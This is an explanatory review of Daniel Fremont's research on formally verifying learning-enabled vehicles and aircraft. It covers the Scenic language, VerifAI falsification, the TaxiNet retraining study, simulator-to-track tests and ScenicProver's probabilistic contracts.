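# Daniel Fremont on formal methods and verified AI for learning-enabled systems

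## What does Daniel Fremont say must be modelled before a learning system can be verified?

Daniel J. Fremont is an associate professor of computer science and engineering at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He works on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system must do and for proving or testing that it does so. He applies them mainly to learning-enabled systems, meaning cars, aircraft and robots with at least one component that engineers trained from data instead of programming by hand. These components are hard to check because there are no written rules to inspect for, say, how a neural network recognises a pedestrian in a camera image.

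Fremont's biography at UC Santa Cruz lists a degree in mathematics and physics from MIT and a Berkeley doctorate in Logic and the Methodology of Science. The dissertation, *Algorithmic Improvisation* (2019), is about how to build systems that behave randomly and still come with proofs, such as a patrol robot whose route is hard to predict but always meets its safety requirements. Sanjit Seshia, a Berkeley professor, supervised the dissertation and co-wrote most of the work described below. Part of the dissertation covers Scenic, a programming language for describing a vehicle's surroundings. Fremont leads Scenic's development, according to *Daniel Fremont*, a profile from the university's open-source office (UCSC OSPO).

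On his home page at UC Santa Cruz, Fremont lists four tasks that formal methods cover: specifying a system, its environment and its requirements precisely; proving that the system meets the specification; generating a correct system automatically from the specification; and testing "in a principled way when full verification is intractable". Including testing is a large concession to practice, and most of the published results on learning-enabled vehicles are of this kind. Counting such testing as part of formal methods is also established usage. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) include simulation that makes a best-effort search for violations, provided the search starts from a formal specification.

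The question in both proof and testing is whether every possible behaviour of a system S in its environment E satisfies a requirement Φ. All three must be modelled for that question to be well defined.

Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, take this as their starting point for self-driving cars and explain why it is hard to satisfy. A modern car contains hundreds of components and hundreds of millions of lines of software. It encounters more traffic situations than anyone can test, many involving unpredictable people. Its perception runs on large neural networks that are close to black boxes. Their goal is to guarantee safety "against reasonably complete scenarios".

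The three authors do not say how complete a "reasonably" complete model must be, or who decides. They do say that any guarantee holds only relative to a stated environment, which for a vehicle means its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is designed to operate. In *VERIFAI*, the paper introducing the group's open-source testing toolkit, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) consider it difficult or impossible to model such environments exhaustively, and offer a way to record the designer's assumptions instead. E is therefore a list of assumptions, and the value of a proof about S depends on how good those assumptions are.

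S is in one respect the easiest of the three models to build. VerifAI accepts the actual controller and perception code, so the engineer can use the software itself instead of modelling it, and then add a model of the vehicle's physics. Most of Fremont's modelling effort has gone into E.

### Describing the surroundings: Scenic

*Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019) presents a probabilistic programming language, in which variables can take random values, for modelling a system's environment. A Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes (arrangements of objects in space) and, since a later extension, over how the objects behave. Fremont, Yue and colleagues call environment models of this sort "an essential prerequisite to any formal analysis". The language lets testers describe the structure of real traffic, and they usually want a particular kind, such as a jam or a row of parked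 cars. If a tester instead placed, say, twelve cars at random, some would face sideways or backwards and some would occupy the same space.

The longer journal version of *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) builds the language up from objects. By default, writing `Car` creates a car at a uniformly random position on the road, facing the direction of traffic there. One object must be the `ego`, the viewpoint of the scene. The user then overrides individual defaults. After the line `ego = Car`, a scene with a badly parked car takes three more instructions.

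- `spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb` picks a random point on the stretch of kerb that the ego car can see. The point carries a direction, that of the road beside it.
- `badAngle = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(10, 20) deg` picks a sign and then an angle between 10 and 20 degrees, so the car can be crooked either way.
- `Car left of spot by 0.5, facing badAngle relative to roadDirection` places a car half a metre from the kerb and turns it by that angle.

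The half metre in the last line runs from the kerb to the car's near edge, but an object's position in Scenic is its centre. The position therefore depends on the car's width, which depends on its model, which is random. The software automatically finds these dependencies and evaluates them in a workable order.

Scenic's default hard constraints require objects to stay inside the workspace, not overlap, and be visible from the ego car. Users add others with `require`. A hard constraint discards every outcome that breaks it and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the program requires x > 0.5, then x becomes uniform between 0.5 and 1. Scenic enforces a soft constraint with a specified probability p and ignores it otherwise, so the condition holds in at least that share of scenes. This is useful for training data, where one might want at least 90% of images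 to include a car on the right-hand side of the road.

Behaviours extend a scene through time. A behaviour is a function that chooses an agent's actions at each time step, such as the throttle and steering values that keep a car in its lane. The simulator carries out the actions, moves the world forward one step and returns the new positions. Interrupts let the user add conditions to an existing behaviour without rewriting it. For example, a car can follow its lane but brake fully whenever any object is within 5 metres. Formally, one sample from a dynamic program is a starting scene plus a policy, a rule that maps everything that has happened so far to the agents' next actions.

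Scenic uses rejection sampling. It generates a scene, checks the requirements, and if any fails, discards the scene and tries again. This yields exactly the distribution the program defines, but it can be slow, and it never stops if the requirements are impossible. Fremont and co-authors use geometry to rule out some failing scenes before they are generated. A car's centre cannot be closer to the road's edge than the car's smallest half-width, so the sampler can skip that strip. A car that must reach an intersection within T seconds at a top speed of v cannot start more than v × T away. Such pruning reduced the number of samples by a factor of three or more in some cases. With it, every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most a few hundred attempts, or a few seconds.

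#### The car-detector experiment

To test whether such programs are useful, Fremont and colleagues used SqueezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around cars in road images. They rendered Scenic scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and scored the network on precision, the share of its boxes that match a real car, and recall, the share of cars it detects.

The first test varied the weather and time of day. The team trained the network on 4,000 generic images, 1,000 each from scenarios with one, two, three and four cars. Precision was 83.1% on new generic images, 85.7% on sunny noons and 72.8% on rainy midnights, while recall stayed between 92.6% and 94.3%. Rain was less common than sunny weather in the training distribution, which probably explains the lower precision on rainy midnights.

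The second test changed the training data. The baseline was 5,000 images from the "Driving in the Matrix" dataset, whose makers took screenshots while the game's own AI drove around. Fremont and co-authors replaced 250 of these images (5%) with Scenic images in which one car partly hides another, then retrained the model and averaged the results over eight runs.

| Training images | Precision, ordinary test | Recall, ordinary test | Precision, overlapping cars | Recall, overlapping cars |
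|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Matrix | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 65.7 ± 4.0 |
| 95% Matrix, 5% Scenic | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 37.0 ± 1.6 | 68.9 ± 3.2 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |

Precision on the hard case rose by about six points, and performance on the ordinary case did not drop. However, the two precision ranges overlap, and the recall gain is well within the noise. A bigger reservation is that the overlapping test images came from the same Scenic program as the added training images, and the same game rendered all the images, so the comparison involved no real photographs. The result supports the fairly narrow claim that if a designer can describe a hard case, the network can get better at cases that fit the description.

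The third test seems to be the best evidence for the value of writing the environment as a program. The network had mistaken one car for three. The team wrote a scenario that reproduced the image, then varied one aspect at a time, generating 150 images per variant. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision to 80.3%, while changing only the background left it at 50.5%. Further rounds suggested that the network had trouble with cars close to the camera and seen at a shallow angle. Replacing a tenth of the generic training set with images of close-up cars raised precision from 82.9% to 87.4% and lowered recall by about one point. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original misread image instead, a standard remedy, lowered precision to 78.7%.

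### Writing down the requirement

Verification needs a specification, Φ, as well as a model of the surroundings. Φ is hard to write for perception, because nobody knows how to define "pedestrian" as a condition on pixel values. Dreossi and colleagues get around this by specifying the whole vehicle, requiring that the car not come too close to anyone without defining what the network should report.

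Such requirements concern stretches of time, so the group writes them in temporal logic, which adds operators like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a self-driving car with a pedestrian dummy on a test track, using the formula **G**(dist > 2.5 m). **G** means "at every moment", and dist is the distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian.

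A formula like this is true or false of a run, but it also yields a number, the robustness value ρ, which measures by how much the run satisfies or violates it. Here ρ is the smallest distance during the run minus 2.5 m. In an invented run with distances of 6.0, 3.1 and 2.2 m at three successive moments, ρ = 2.2 − 2.5 = −0.3, so the car has violated the requirement by 30 centimetres. If the last distance had been 2.7 m, ρ would have been +0.2 and the car would have narrowly passed. An "always" requirement is scored at the worst moment of a run, and an "eventually" requirement at the best. Search software can use ρ to distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass and move towards failure, which it could not do with only a true or false result.

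The threshold is also a modelling decision. The test car measured 2.1 m from its centre to its front bumper and 0.95 m to its side. In the invented run, a pedestrian 2.2 m from the car's centre scores −0.3 whether they are in front of the car and practically touching it, or to the side with more than a metre to spare. Fremont and colleagues noticed this problem on the track, where some violations were not near-collisions, and planned to measure the distance between surfaces in future.

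True-or-false requirements are also a poor fit for driving in general. In their 2021 paper, Fremont and colleagues call for specifications that blend logical conditions with functions measuring risk. They also want a way to rank requirements, since a car sometimes cannot meet them all, and they point to "rulebooks", which arrange rules in a hierarchy. (They would like contracts too, which state what one component guarantees if its assumptions hold.)

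Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) have since worked out the ranking idea in detail in *ScenicRules*. Fremont is not an author, though both of the 2021 co-authors are. One motivating case is a Waymo car that swerved towards the opposite side of the road because a scooter rider had fallen in front of it. The car could not both keep its lane and avoid the rider. The benchmark combines Scenic programs with 19 formalised driving objectives and a priority order. Each rule gets a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, and a run's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. Suppose there are four rules, with the collision rule at the top, one rule second and two tied at the bottom. Their weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A run that collides and also passes too close on the right scores 8 + 1 = 9. Breaking every rule except the collision rule scores only 6, so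 a collision always counts as worse than breaking all the other rules together.

The error value depends on which rules a run breaks and not on how badly, so Chang and colleagues also give every rule its own violation score. Scoring clearance by the single closest approach favours a driver who is always slightly too close over one who is much too close once, while adding up every shortfall reverses that ranking. Neither method is obviously the correct reading of "keep your distance", but the team did compare its rules with a public dataset of human preferences between trajectories and reports good agreement.

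### Semantic features instead of pixels

The remaining choice is what E should vary, and Fremont and co-authors choose semantic features, meaning properties of the world such as the time of day or the position of a car. Much research on fooling neural networks instead varies pixels to create adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, often imperceptible change that makes a trained network misclassify them. One standard method changes every pixel by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction increases the network's error L: x* = x + ε · sign(∇L).

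The argument goes back to a paper Fremont did not co-author, *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, by Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018). Part of the argument is that there are far too many possible images to search thoroughly. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, each with 256 settings, which makes 256^1,800,000 possible images. Another part is that many misclassifications are harmless. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia analyse an automatic emergency brake twice, once assuming that its image classifier is always right and once assuming that it is always wrong. The classifier's mistakes can matter only in situations that are safe under the first assumption and unsafe under the second, so the search for mistakes concentrates there. By varying only the other car's distance, its sideways position and the brightness, they found one misclassified car too far away to be a hazard and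 another close enough to threaten a safety violation.

The 2021 paper adopts the same reasoning, which *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) states most plainly. It says the failures it found "could easily arise in the real world, unlike pixel-level adversarial examples". This argument is persuasive about accidents, since afternoon shadows do fall on runways. It has less force against a deliberate attacker, who can choose an unnatural input. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia accept this limit, presenting semantic changes as a priority while still thinking that arbitrary ones deserve attention for security.

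The modeller chooses which features can vary, so a search can miss failures that depend on a feature left out. VerifAI found a case in which a network missed traffic cones because the broken-down car behind them was orange, but only because Dreossi and colleagues had let the car's colour vary. If they had fixed it at grey, the search would have missed this failure. In the taxiing study, Fremont and colleagues initially included tyre marks on the runway as a feature, then dropped them when the effect proved negligible. That was sensible, but the evidence came from one network, and a retrained one might react differently. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019) altered images through adjustable attributes in a generative model, and the attacks became more effective as the number of attributes grew. This suggests that a short feature list can miss failures, but the work tested image classifiers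 rather than whole vehicles, so it is weaker evidence of how large the problem is for vehicles.

A semantic feature space makes the search smaller, but the network's behaviour can still depend on details outside that space. A renderer has to turn a semantic description into an image before the network can process it, and two renderers will draw "four o'clock, light cloud" differently. Fremont and colleagues list rendering among the possible reasons why their simulated and real tests diverged, and say that even small rendering details could change how the perception software behaves.

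### Knowing what the model contains

Even a modeller who has picked good features may not know exactly what distribution the program describes. UCSC OSPO's *Scenic*, a 2026 project page with Fremont as one of two mentors, proposes building a visualiser because "it can be difficult to interpret what exactly this distribution represents". The difficulty arises because the Scenic language gives a default car a uniformly random position on the road, but then rules out positions where the car is not visible or overlaps something. The resulting distribution is no longer uniform, and no line of the program states its shape. This matters most for claims about frequency. Fremont and colleagues describe a Scenic program as specifying the environments in which a system should work "with high probability", and a reader who cannot picture the distribution cannot judge how meaningful that probability is.

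Scenic has attracted users despite this problem, and its project page lists Boeing, Meta, Deutsche Bahn and Toyota among them. *VAST* (2026), a toolchain for testing self-driving software, uses Scenic instead of the industry standard, OpenSCENARIO, on the grounds that Scenic is the most suitable mature language for generating scenarios probabilistically.

Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, prefer to start from OpenSCENARIO's newer declarative form. They object that Scenic is "operational", meaning that users have to spell out how each scenario unfolds. In the declarative form, an overtaking scenario states only that one car begins 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane and ends 5 to 10 metres ahead of it. RoadLogic turns this into a logic problem, uses a solver to find a sequence of manoeuvres that fits, uses a motion planner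 to turn the sequence into realistic trajectories, and checks the finished simulation against the original description. The objection overstates the contrast a little, since Scenic's `require` statements are also declarative, but RoadLogic does save users from scripting the manoeuvre. It varies scenarios by sampling parameters, but a claim such as "safe in 98% of rush-hour overtakes" would still need someone to specify how often each kind of overtake occurs.

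## What can falsification show, and what can it not guarantee?

Once engineers have modelled the surroundings and written a requirement, software can search for a run that breaks the requirement. Researchers call this search falsification, and each run it finds is a counterexample. VerifAI searches in a loop:

1. A sampler picks a point in the feature space, such as 2 pm, no clouds and an aircraft 3 m left of the centreline.
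2. A simulator runs the whole system from that starting point.
3. A monitor computes the run's robustness value ρ (negative for a violation).
4. VerifAI records the point and its ρ in a table.
5. The sampler picks another point, in some cases using the table to choose it.

Dreossi and colleagues call a sampler passive if it does not use earlier results. Uniform random sampling is the simplest kind. A Halton sequence is also passive, but it spreads points more evenly, so a few tests leave fewer large gaps. Active samplers use earlier results to choose new points. Cross-entropy sampling starts with a probability distribution over the features, finds the sampled points with the worst ρ, shifts the distribution towards them and repeats. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of how ρ depends on the features and uses it to choose the most promising point to test next.

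Active search is most useful when failures are rare and simulations are slow, but it relies on assumptions. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, warn that users of Bayesian optimisation often choose these assumptions for ease of computation, and that the method can do much worse on complicated requirements. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, ran many simulations at once to speed up the search, and extended it to several requirements ranked by priority.

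Even simple searches find failures in systems that seem to work. Dreossi and colleagues trained a neural network for 100,000 episodes to balance a pole on a moving cart, then varied the starting position and the pole's mass and length. The network failed in 38 of 1,000 sampled configurations. They also simulated variations on a 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a human driver turned left into a self-driving car. They wanted to find out how much warning a "smart intersection" would have to give to prevent such a crash.

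### Finding and repairing failures in TaxiNet

The most complete use of VerifAI is the 2020 study of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing feeds a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering command. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Fremont and colleagues started many tests up to 8 m away, so for these they required only that the aircraft get within 1.5 m in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the simulation ended at 30 seconds.

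The search varied six semantic parameters: two coordinates for the starting position, the heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. Boeing did not at first tell the Berkeley team which images it had used for training, so the team could not aim at known gaps. (The published figures come from a second round, after the team had learned the training details and trained its own copy of the network. The results were qualitatively the same.)

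Random sampling was enough to find failures. In over 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway in 9.1% of runs.

To find out why, the team plotted ρ against each parameter. Performance was consistently poor in the early morning, probably because of the dim light. It was also poor at 2 to 3 pm under clear skies, even though the image was bright and TaxiNet did very well at noon. The team compared images and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, and that clouds make it much fainter. They then ran a new scenario with no clouds, varying only the time of day, once with shadows rendered and once without. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

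The other striking pattern was that the aircraft veered completely off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along it. The airport map showed another runway crossing at about 1,450 m, where the centreline and edge markings were obscured in the simulated images. The obscured markings very plausibly explain the failure, but the evidence is weaker than for the shadow because the team did not restore the markings and repeat the test.

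To find out which component was at fault, the team then replaced the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position and heading and reran the counterexamples. Every run now met the requirement, so the network's errors had caused the failures, and the controller was adequate when it had correct information. The controller may still be worth changing, too. A 2021 tutorial by Seshia, Torfah and colleagues, *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, describes a car whose network judged traffic cones 30 m away to be 14.5 m away, and suggests redesigning the controller as well as retraining the network.

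Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on new images drawn from their Scenic program, which covered a wide range of conditions. They kept the training set the same size.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| New, Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| New, with extra weight on the intersection and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

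Retraining on the new images removed TaxiNet's dependence on time of day and clouds. The version with extra weight on difficult places usually stayed on the runway at the intersection, though it still strayed several metres from the centreline. It did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. The team calls the remaining 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", but notes that TaxiNet is a prototype Boeing did not intend to deploy. Part of the gain may come from the training images resembling the test images, since the same Scenic program generated both.

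A year later, Fremont and colleagues described this kind of work more ambitiously in a 2021 paper. They recommended adding counterexamples to the training data and wrote that the retrained components "provide stronger guarantees of safety than the original components", citing TaxiNet as an example. The results in the appendix to the TaxiNet study are less encouraging. The team took the network that had scored 82%, enlarged its training set by 20% and trained it further. Adding more generic images raised the score to 85%. Adding images from conditions where cross-entropy sampling had found failures left it at 82%, and adding images of the runway intersection lowered it to 73%.

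So concentrating on failures helped when the team built a new training set and hurt when it added to an existing one. These are single comparisons on one network, and counterexample-guided training may well do better elsewhere. But all of these results are pass rates in a simulator, so "guarantees" is the wrong word for them. The 2021 tutorial, which Fremont co-presented, more carefully states that retraining cannot eliminate all counterexamples.

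### What a pass rate means

A single violating run refutes the claim that a system meets its requirement in every environment the model allows, however the sampler found that run. Finding no counterexample does not prove the claim. Even if 4,000 runs all pass, the next could fail, because position, heading and time vary continuously and the tests cover only a finite number of their values. An active search that finds nothing may have concentrated on the wrong region. Even a successful search can give a narrow view of how the system fails. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored.

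A pass rate is also easy to misread because it depends on how the test conditions were chosen. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats estimating the probability of failure as a separate task from falsification, and defines that probability relative to a distribution over the disturbances a system faces. TaxiNet's 55.2% pass rate came from a program that sampled times evenly between 6 am and 6 pm, included rain in a third of runs, and started the aircraft up to 8 m off the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. If aircraft normally start close to the centreline, the pass rate in use could be quite different.

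Active search distorts the figure further because it changes the distribution. When the team applied cross-entropy sampling to one of the retrained networks, about 1,200 runs moved about 79% of the probability to the stretch between 1,400 and 1,600 m, a tenth of the runway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network fails 60% of the time on that stretch and 10% of the time elsewhere. Under even sampling, its failure rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15%. Under the shifted distribution, the same network's failure rate is 0.79 × 60% + 0.21 × 10%, or about 50%. The shifted sample is very useful for debugging, but its failure rate is not a measure of risk. Random samples from a fixed program do estimate the failure rate under that program, and *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) builds on this to obtain probabilistic guarantees.

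### From the simulator to the test track

So far the counterexamples refute claims about a simulated system. To see whether they also occur in a physical one, Fremont and colleagues tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software, at GoMentum Station in Concord, California. The simulator contained a detailed digital copy of the site. In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then continues. The researchers varied when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they hesitate.

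VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations, of which 2% broke the 2.5 m safety limit. The failures had no simple relation to the parameters, so a few hand-picked tests could easily have missed them. The team chose seven cases to test on the track. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed but were near failures in the parameter space, and two had passed and were near only safe cases. The team left out another group of failures, which had long starting delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

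Track testing is laborious. Eight people needed half a day to set up and calibrate the equipment, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. The seven cases produced 23 runs with a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 cases, 8 runs) | 5 | 3 |
| Safe (5 cases, 15 runs) | 1 | 14 |

In one of the five unsafe runs, the car braked, repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated, and then hit the dummy. The two cases that had failed in simulation each failed in at least two of four attempts on the track, so neither was merely an artefact of the simulator. This is good evidence that the search can find real failures. However, the study did not include track tests chosen without simulation, so it does not show how much better the method is than an experienced tester's guesses.

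The 14 safe runs out of 15 are limited evidence of safety. The runs were repeats of five selected cases. Even if they had been 15 independent random tests, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of unsafe runs would extend to about 32%.

The exception, test M3, is also worrying. Its minimum distance was 5.85 m in simulation but 1.94 m in one track run, a very near miss. The simulated clearance did not indicate a risk, since it was larger than the 5.45 m in one of the cases the team considered robustly safe. The only sign of danger was that similar parameter values had produced failures. The robustly safe case also came within 2.79 m in one track run, only 29 cm inside the limit.

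In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) use "false confidence" for a test that passes in simulation but fails physically, and "false alarm" for one that fails in simulation but not in reality. They ask researchers to publish paired results like those in the table above, including both kinds of disagreement. This is still uncommon. Only eight of the 235 studies they reviewed reported pass/fail or disengagement rates.

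#### Measuring the gap

Some of the disagreement came from imprecise equipment, since a person had to trigger the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To separate this imprecision from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs with accurate GPS logs, worked out the actual timings, and simulated each run five more times with those timings.

The team compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two timed paths, combining differences in position and timing. Two paths have a distance of 1 if they are identical except for a 1 m difference at a single point, or if they are identical but one runs a second later. The average distance between a track run and its simulations ranged from 5.05 to 10.88, or roughly 5 to 11 metres or seconds, at a site where the roads are only about 6 m wide. A measure that averages over the whole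 path gave values of about 1, which fits the team's view that the paths were similar overall.

The worst-case figure matters because Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu proved in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (2015) that trajectories close under this metric satisfy similar logical requirements. If engineers knew that the real car's trajectory always stayed within, say, 0.5 of the simulated one, they could prove a slightly stricter requirement in simulation and conclude that the real car meets the original one. With a gap of 5 or more, the requirement proved in simulation would have to be far stricter. As a rough comparison, the largest safety margin in any of the seven simulated cases was 3.45 m. Fremont and colleagues therefore concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough on its own to support guarantees about the real car. Smaller distances would not have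 been enough either, because four measured runs cannot establish a limit for all other runs.

Repeated simulations of the same test also differed, with average distances between 1.11 and 3.67. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. Passing one simulation therefore does not show that a test case is safe, even in simulation.

The team also noticed that the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight slope correctly. They also noted that Apollo ran on different hardware in the car. Practitioners still report similar problems. In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, one participant said that a neural network may behave differently after engineers convert and optimise it for a vehicle's computer. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data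 with Scenario Programs* (2025) proposes a check that may be cheaper than track testing. It involves searching labelled recordings of real driving for moments that match a simulated failure, then running the system on the real sensor data. This can show whether the perception software makes the same mistake, but the recorded scene does not change in response to the car's actions, as it can in a track test.

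### How much testing is enough?

Even with a perfect simulator, testers would still have to determine when to stop testing and how much risk remains. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that current scenario-based testing cannot answer either question. Testers cannot try every combination of conditions, and a measure of coverage, such as the share of scenario types tested, does not translate into a probability of crashing. To calculate that probability, they need the failure rate in each type of scenario and how often the vehicle meets that type in normal operation.

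The GoMentum tests do not provide this information. Fremont and colleagues do not derive the number of simulations, 1,294, from a stopping rule. They drew the pedestrian's timings uniformly from chosen ranges and defined the parameters to suit the track equipment. No one knows how often real pedestrians behave that way, so neither the 2% in simulation nor the track results can be converted into a crash rate.

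Zhao and colleagues also question whether finding more bugs makes a vehicle much safer. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of these could improve safety less than fixing one fault that causes failures often.

In their simplest model, a vehicle has one bug, which causes a failure in a share q of ordinary scenarios, and engineers fix it completely once a test reveals it. After t tests drawn from ordinary driving, the expected failure rate is q(1 − q)^t. If each targeted test instead has a probability d of revealing the bug, the expected rate is q(1 − d)^t, so targeted tests are better exactly when d is greater than q. For example, if q = 0.001, 1,000 tests drawn from ordinary driving reduce the expected rate to about 0.00037. The same number of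 targeted tests reduces it to about 0.000007 if d = 0.005, but only to about 0.00082 if d = 0.0002.

The track tests partly answer this objection. They show that the failures can happen to a physical car, and replaying the logs suggested causes that could matter well beyond this scenario. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, it had alternated between yielding and overtaking. A bug that makes the planner do this when a pedestrian hesitates seems unlikely to appear only once in 5,000 years, but the tests did not measure how often the problem would arise in ordinary traffic.

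The track tests come closest to settling the question of simulation fidelity, because they measured the gap between simulation and reality directly. Zhao and colleagues want more specific evidence that simulated and real tests give nearly the same failure rate. In their invented example, 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%) give only about 83% confidence that the rates differ by less than two percentage points, so the simulator fails a 95% standard. They add that when failures are very rare, a small road sample will usually contain none, and could appear to confirm an inaccurate simulator. GoMentum's 23 runs are far too few for this check, and the team selected the cases because of their simulated results, so their failure rate does not represent the scenario as a whole.

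## How does Fremont's group try to turn tests into guarantees?

In their 2021 paper on self-driving cars, Fremont and colleagues wrote that existing verification methods did not scale to systems with complex learned perception. They thought a solution would need compositional reasoning, in which engineers check each part of a system separately and then derive a conclusion about the whole. ScenicProver, a tool that Vin, Fremont and colleagues described in November 2025 and revised a year later, is the group's attempt to do this.

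Like VerifAI, ScenicProver uses Scenic programs to describe the surroundings. It produces probabilistic guarantees, such as "the car keeps its distance in at least 94% of runs, with 99.8% confidence", rather than searching for failures. Vin and colleagues point out that such a search, called falsification, can find counterexamples but gives no probabilistic guarantee.

### Contracts and sound bounds

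A contract consists of an assumption A and a guarantee G. A run satisfies the contract if G holds or A does not. For example, a laser sensor's contract might guarantee readings within 10 cm of the true distance, assuming good weather. A run in heavy snow satisfies this contract even if the readings are off by more than 10 cm.

Contracts let engineers divide the work. One team can prove that the braking software reacts in time if it receives an accurate distance, while another finds out how often the distance is accurate. ScenicProver expresses both parts of a contract in temporal logic over finite runs, so "always" means "until the run ends".

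Since a Scenic program defines a distribution over runs, each contract has some true probability of holding, which nobody knows. A verification procedure takes the distribution and a confidence level c, and outputs a number p as a lower bound on that probability. The procedure is sound if the bound is correct with probability at least c:

P[p ≤ P(the contract holds)] ≥ c

If engineers repeated a sound procedure many times at 99.9% confidence, no more than about one bound in 1,000 would be too high.

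### Tests, proofs and assumptions

ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence. Simulation, the most widely applicable, works even for a black box. The user fixes the number of tests in advance, directly or through a time budget, because stopping when the results look good would distort the confidence level. ScenicProver samples independent runs from the Scenic program, counts the passes and uses a standard formula, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, to estimate the pass rate.

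If the true pass probability is p, the chance of n passes in a row is pⁿ. When every test passes, the lower bound on p at confidence c is the value that makes this chance equal to 1 − c, which is (1 − c)^(1/n). For 1,000 passes in 1,000 tests at 99.9% confidence, the bound is 0.001^(1/1000), or about 99.3%.

Stronger bounds require many more tests. At the same confidence, a bound of 99.99% requires about 69,000 tests without a failure, and 99.9999% requires about 6.9 million. At 16 seconds per run, roughly the speed of the drone simulations described below, these tests would take 13 days and 3.5 years on the same hardware.

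A proof avoids this problem. ScenicProver can translate a component and its contract into a theorem for Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The user supplies the proof, and if Lean accepts it, the contract holds in every possible run, so p = 1. ScenicProver can translate only loop-free code with arithmetic and a few functions such as minimum, maximum and rounding. This suits a short safety check but in practice rules out a large neural network.

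Finally, the user can assume that a contract holds with a stated probability and confidence, perhaps because a manufacturer has tested the part. ScenicProver then treats the assumption as if a sound procedure had established it.

### Combining the evidence

Suppose the perception system meets its contract in at least a share p₁ of runs, and the brakes meet theirs in at least p₂. Perception then fails in at most 1 − p₁ of runs and the brakes in at most 1 − p₂, so at most (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) of runs include a failure. Both contracts therefore hold in at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 of runs, even in the worst case, where the two failures never occur in the same run. Because the possible failures add up, ten components with bounds of 99% each give a bound of only 90% for the whole system.

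The combined result also requires both bounds to be correct. Vin and colleagues assume the pieces of evidence are independent and multiply their confidence levels, so two bounds at 99.9% give a combined confidence of 99.8%. The independence assumption matters little here, because even without it, the chance that either bound is wrong is at most the sum of the two 0.1% chances of error, or 0.2%.

The paper's new rule, weak merge, saves testing time when a proof covers some conditions but not others. Suppose engineers have proved a contract for sunny weather and must test it in rain. ScenicProver samples starting conditions from the whole scenario. It counts the sunny ones as passes without simulating them, simulates the rainy ones, and calculates the bound from all the samples. This works only if ScenicProver can determine from the starting conditions whether the proof applies.

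### The braking study

In the first case study, a car with automatic emergency braking must stay more than 5 m behind the car in front. It has three distance sensors. The radar sometimes reads too high when the car in front is narrow, the laser sometimes reads too low in rain or snow, and the camera has a small random error. A filter takes the median of the three readings.

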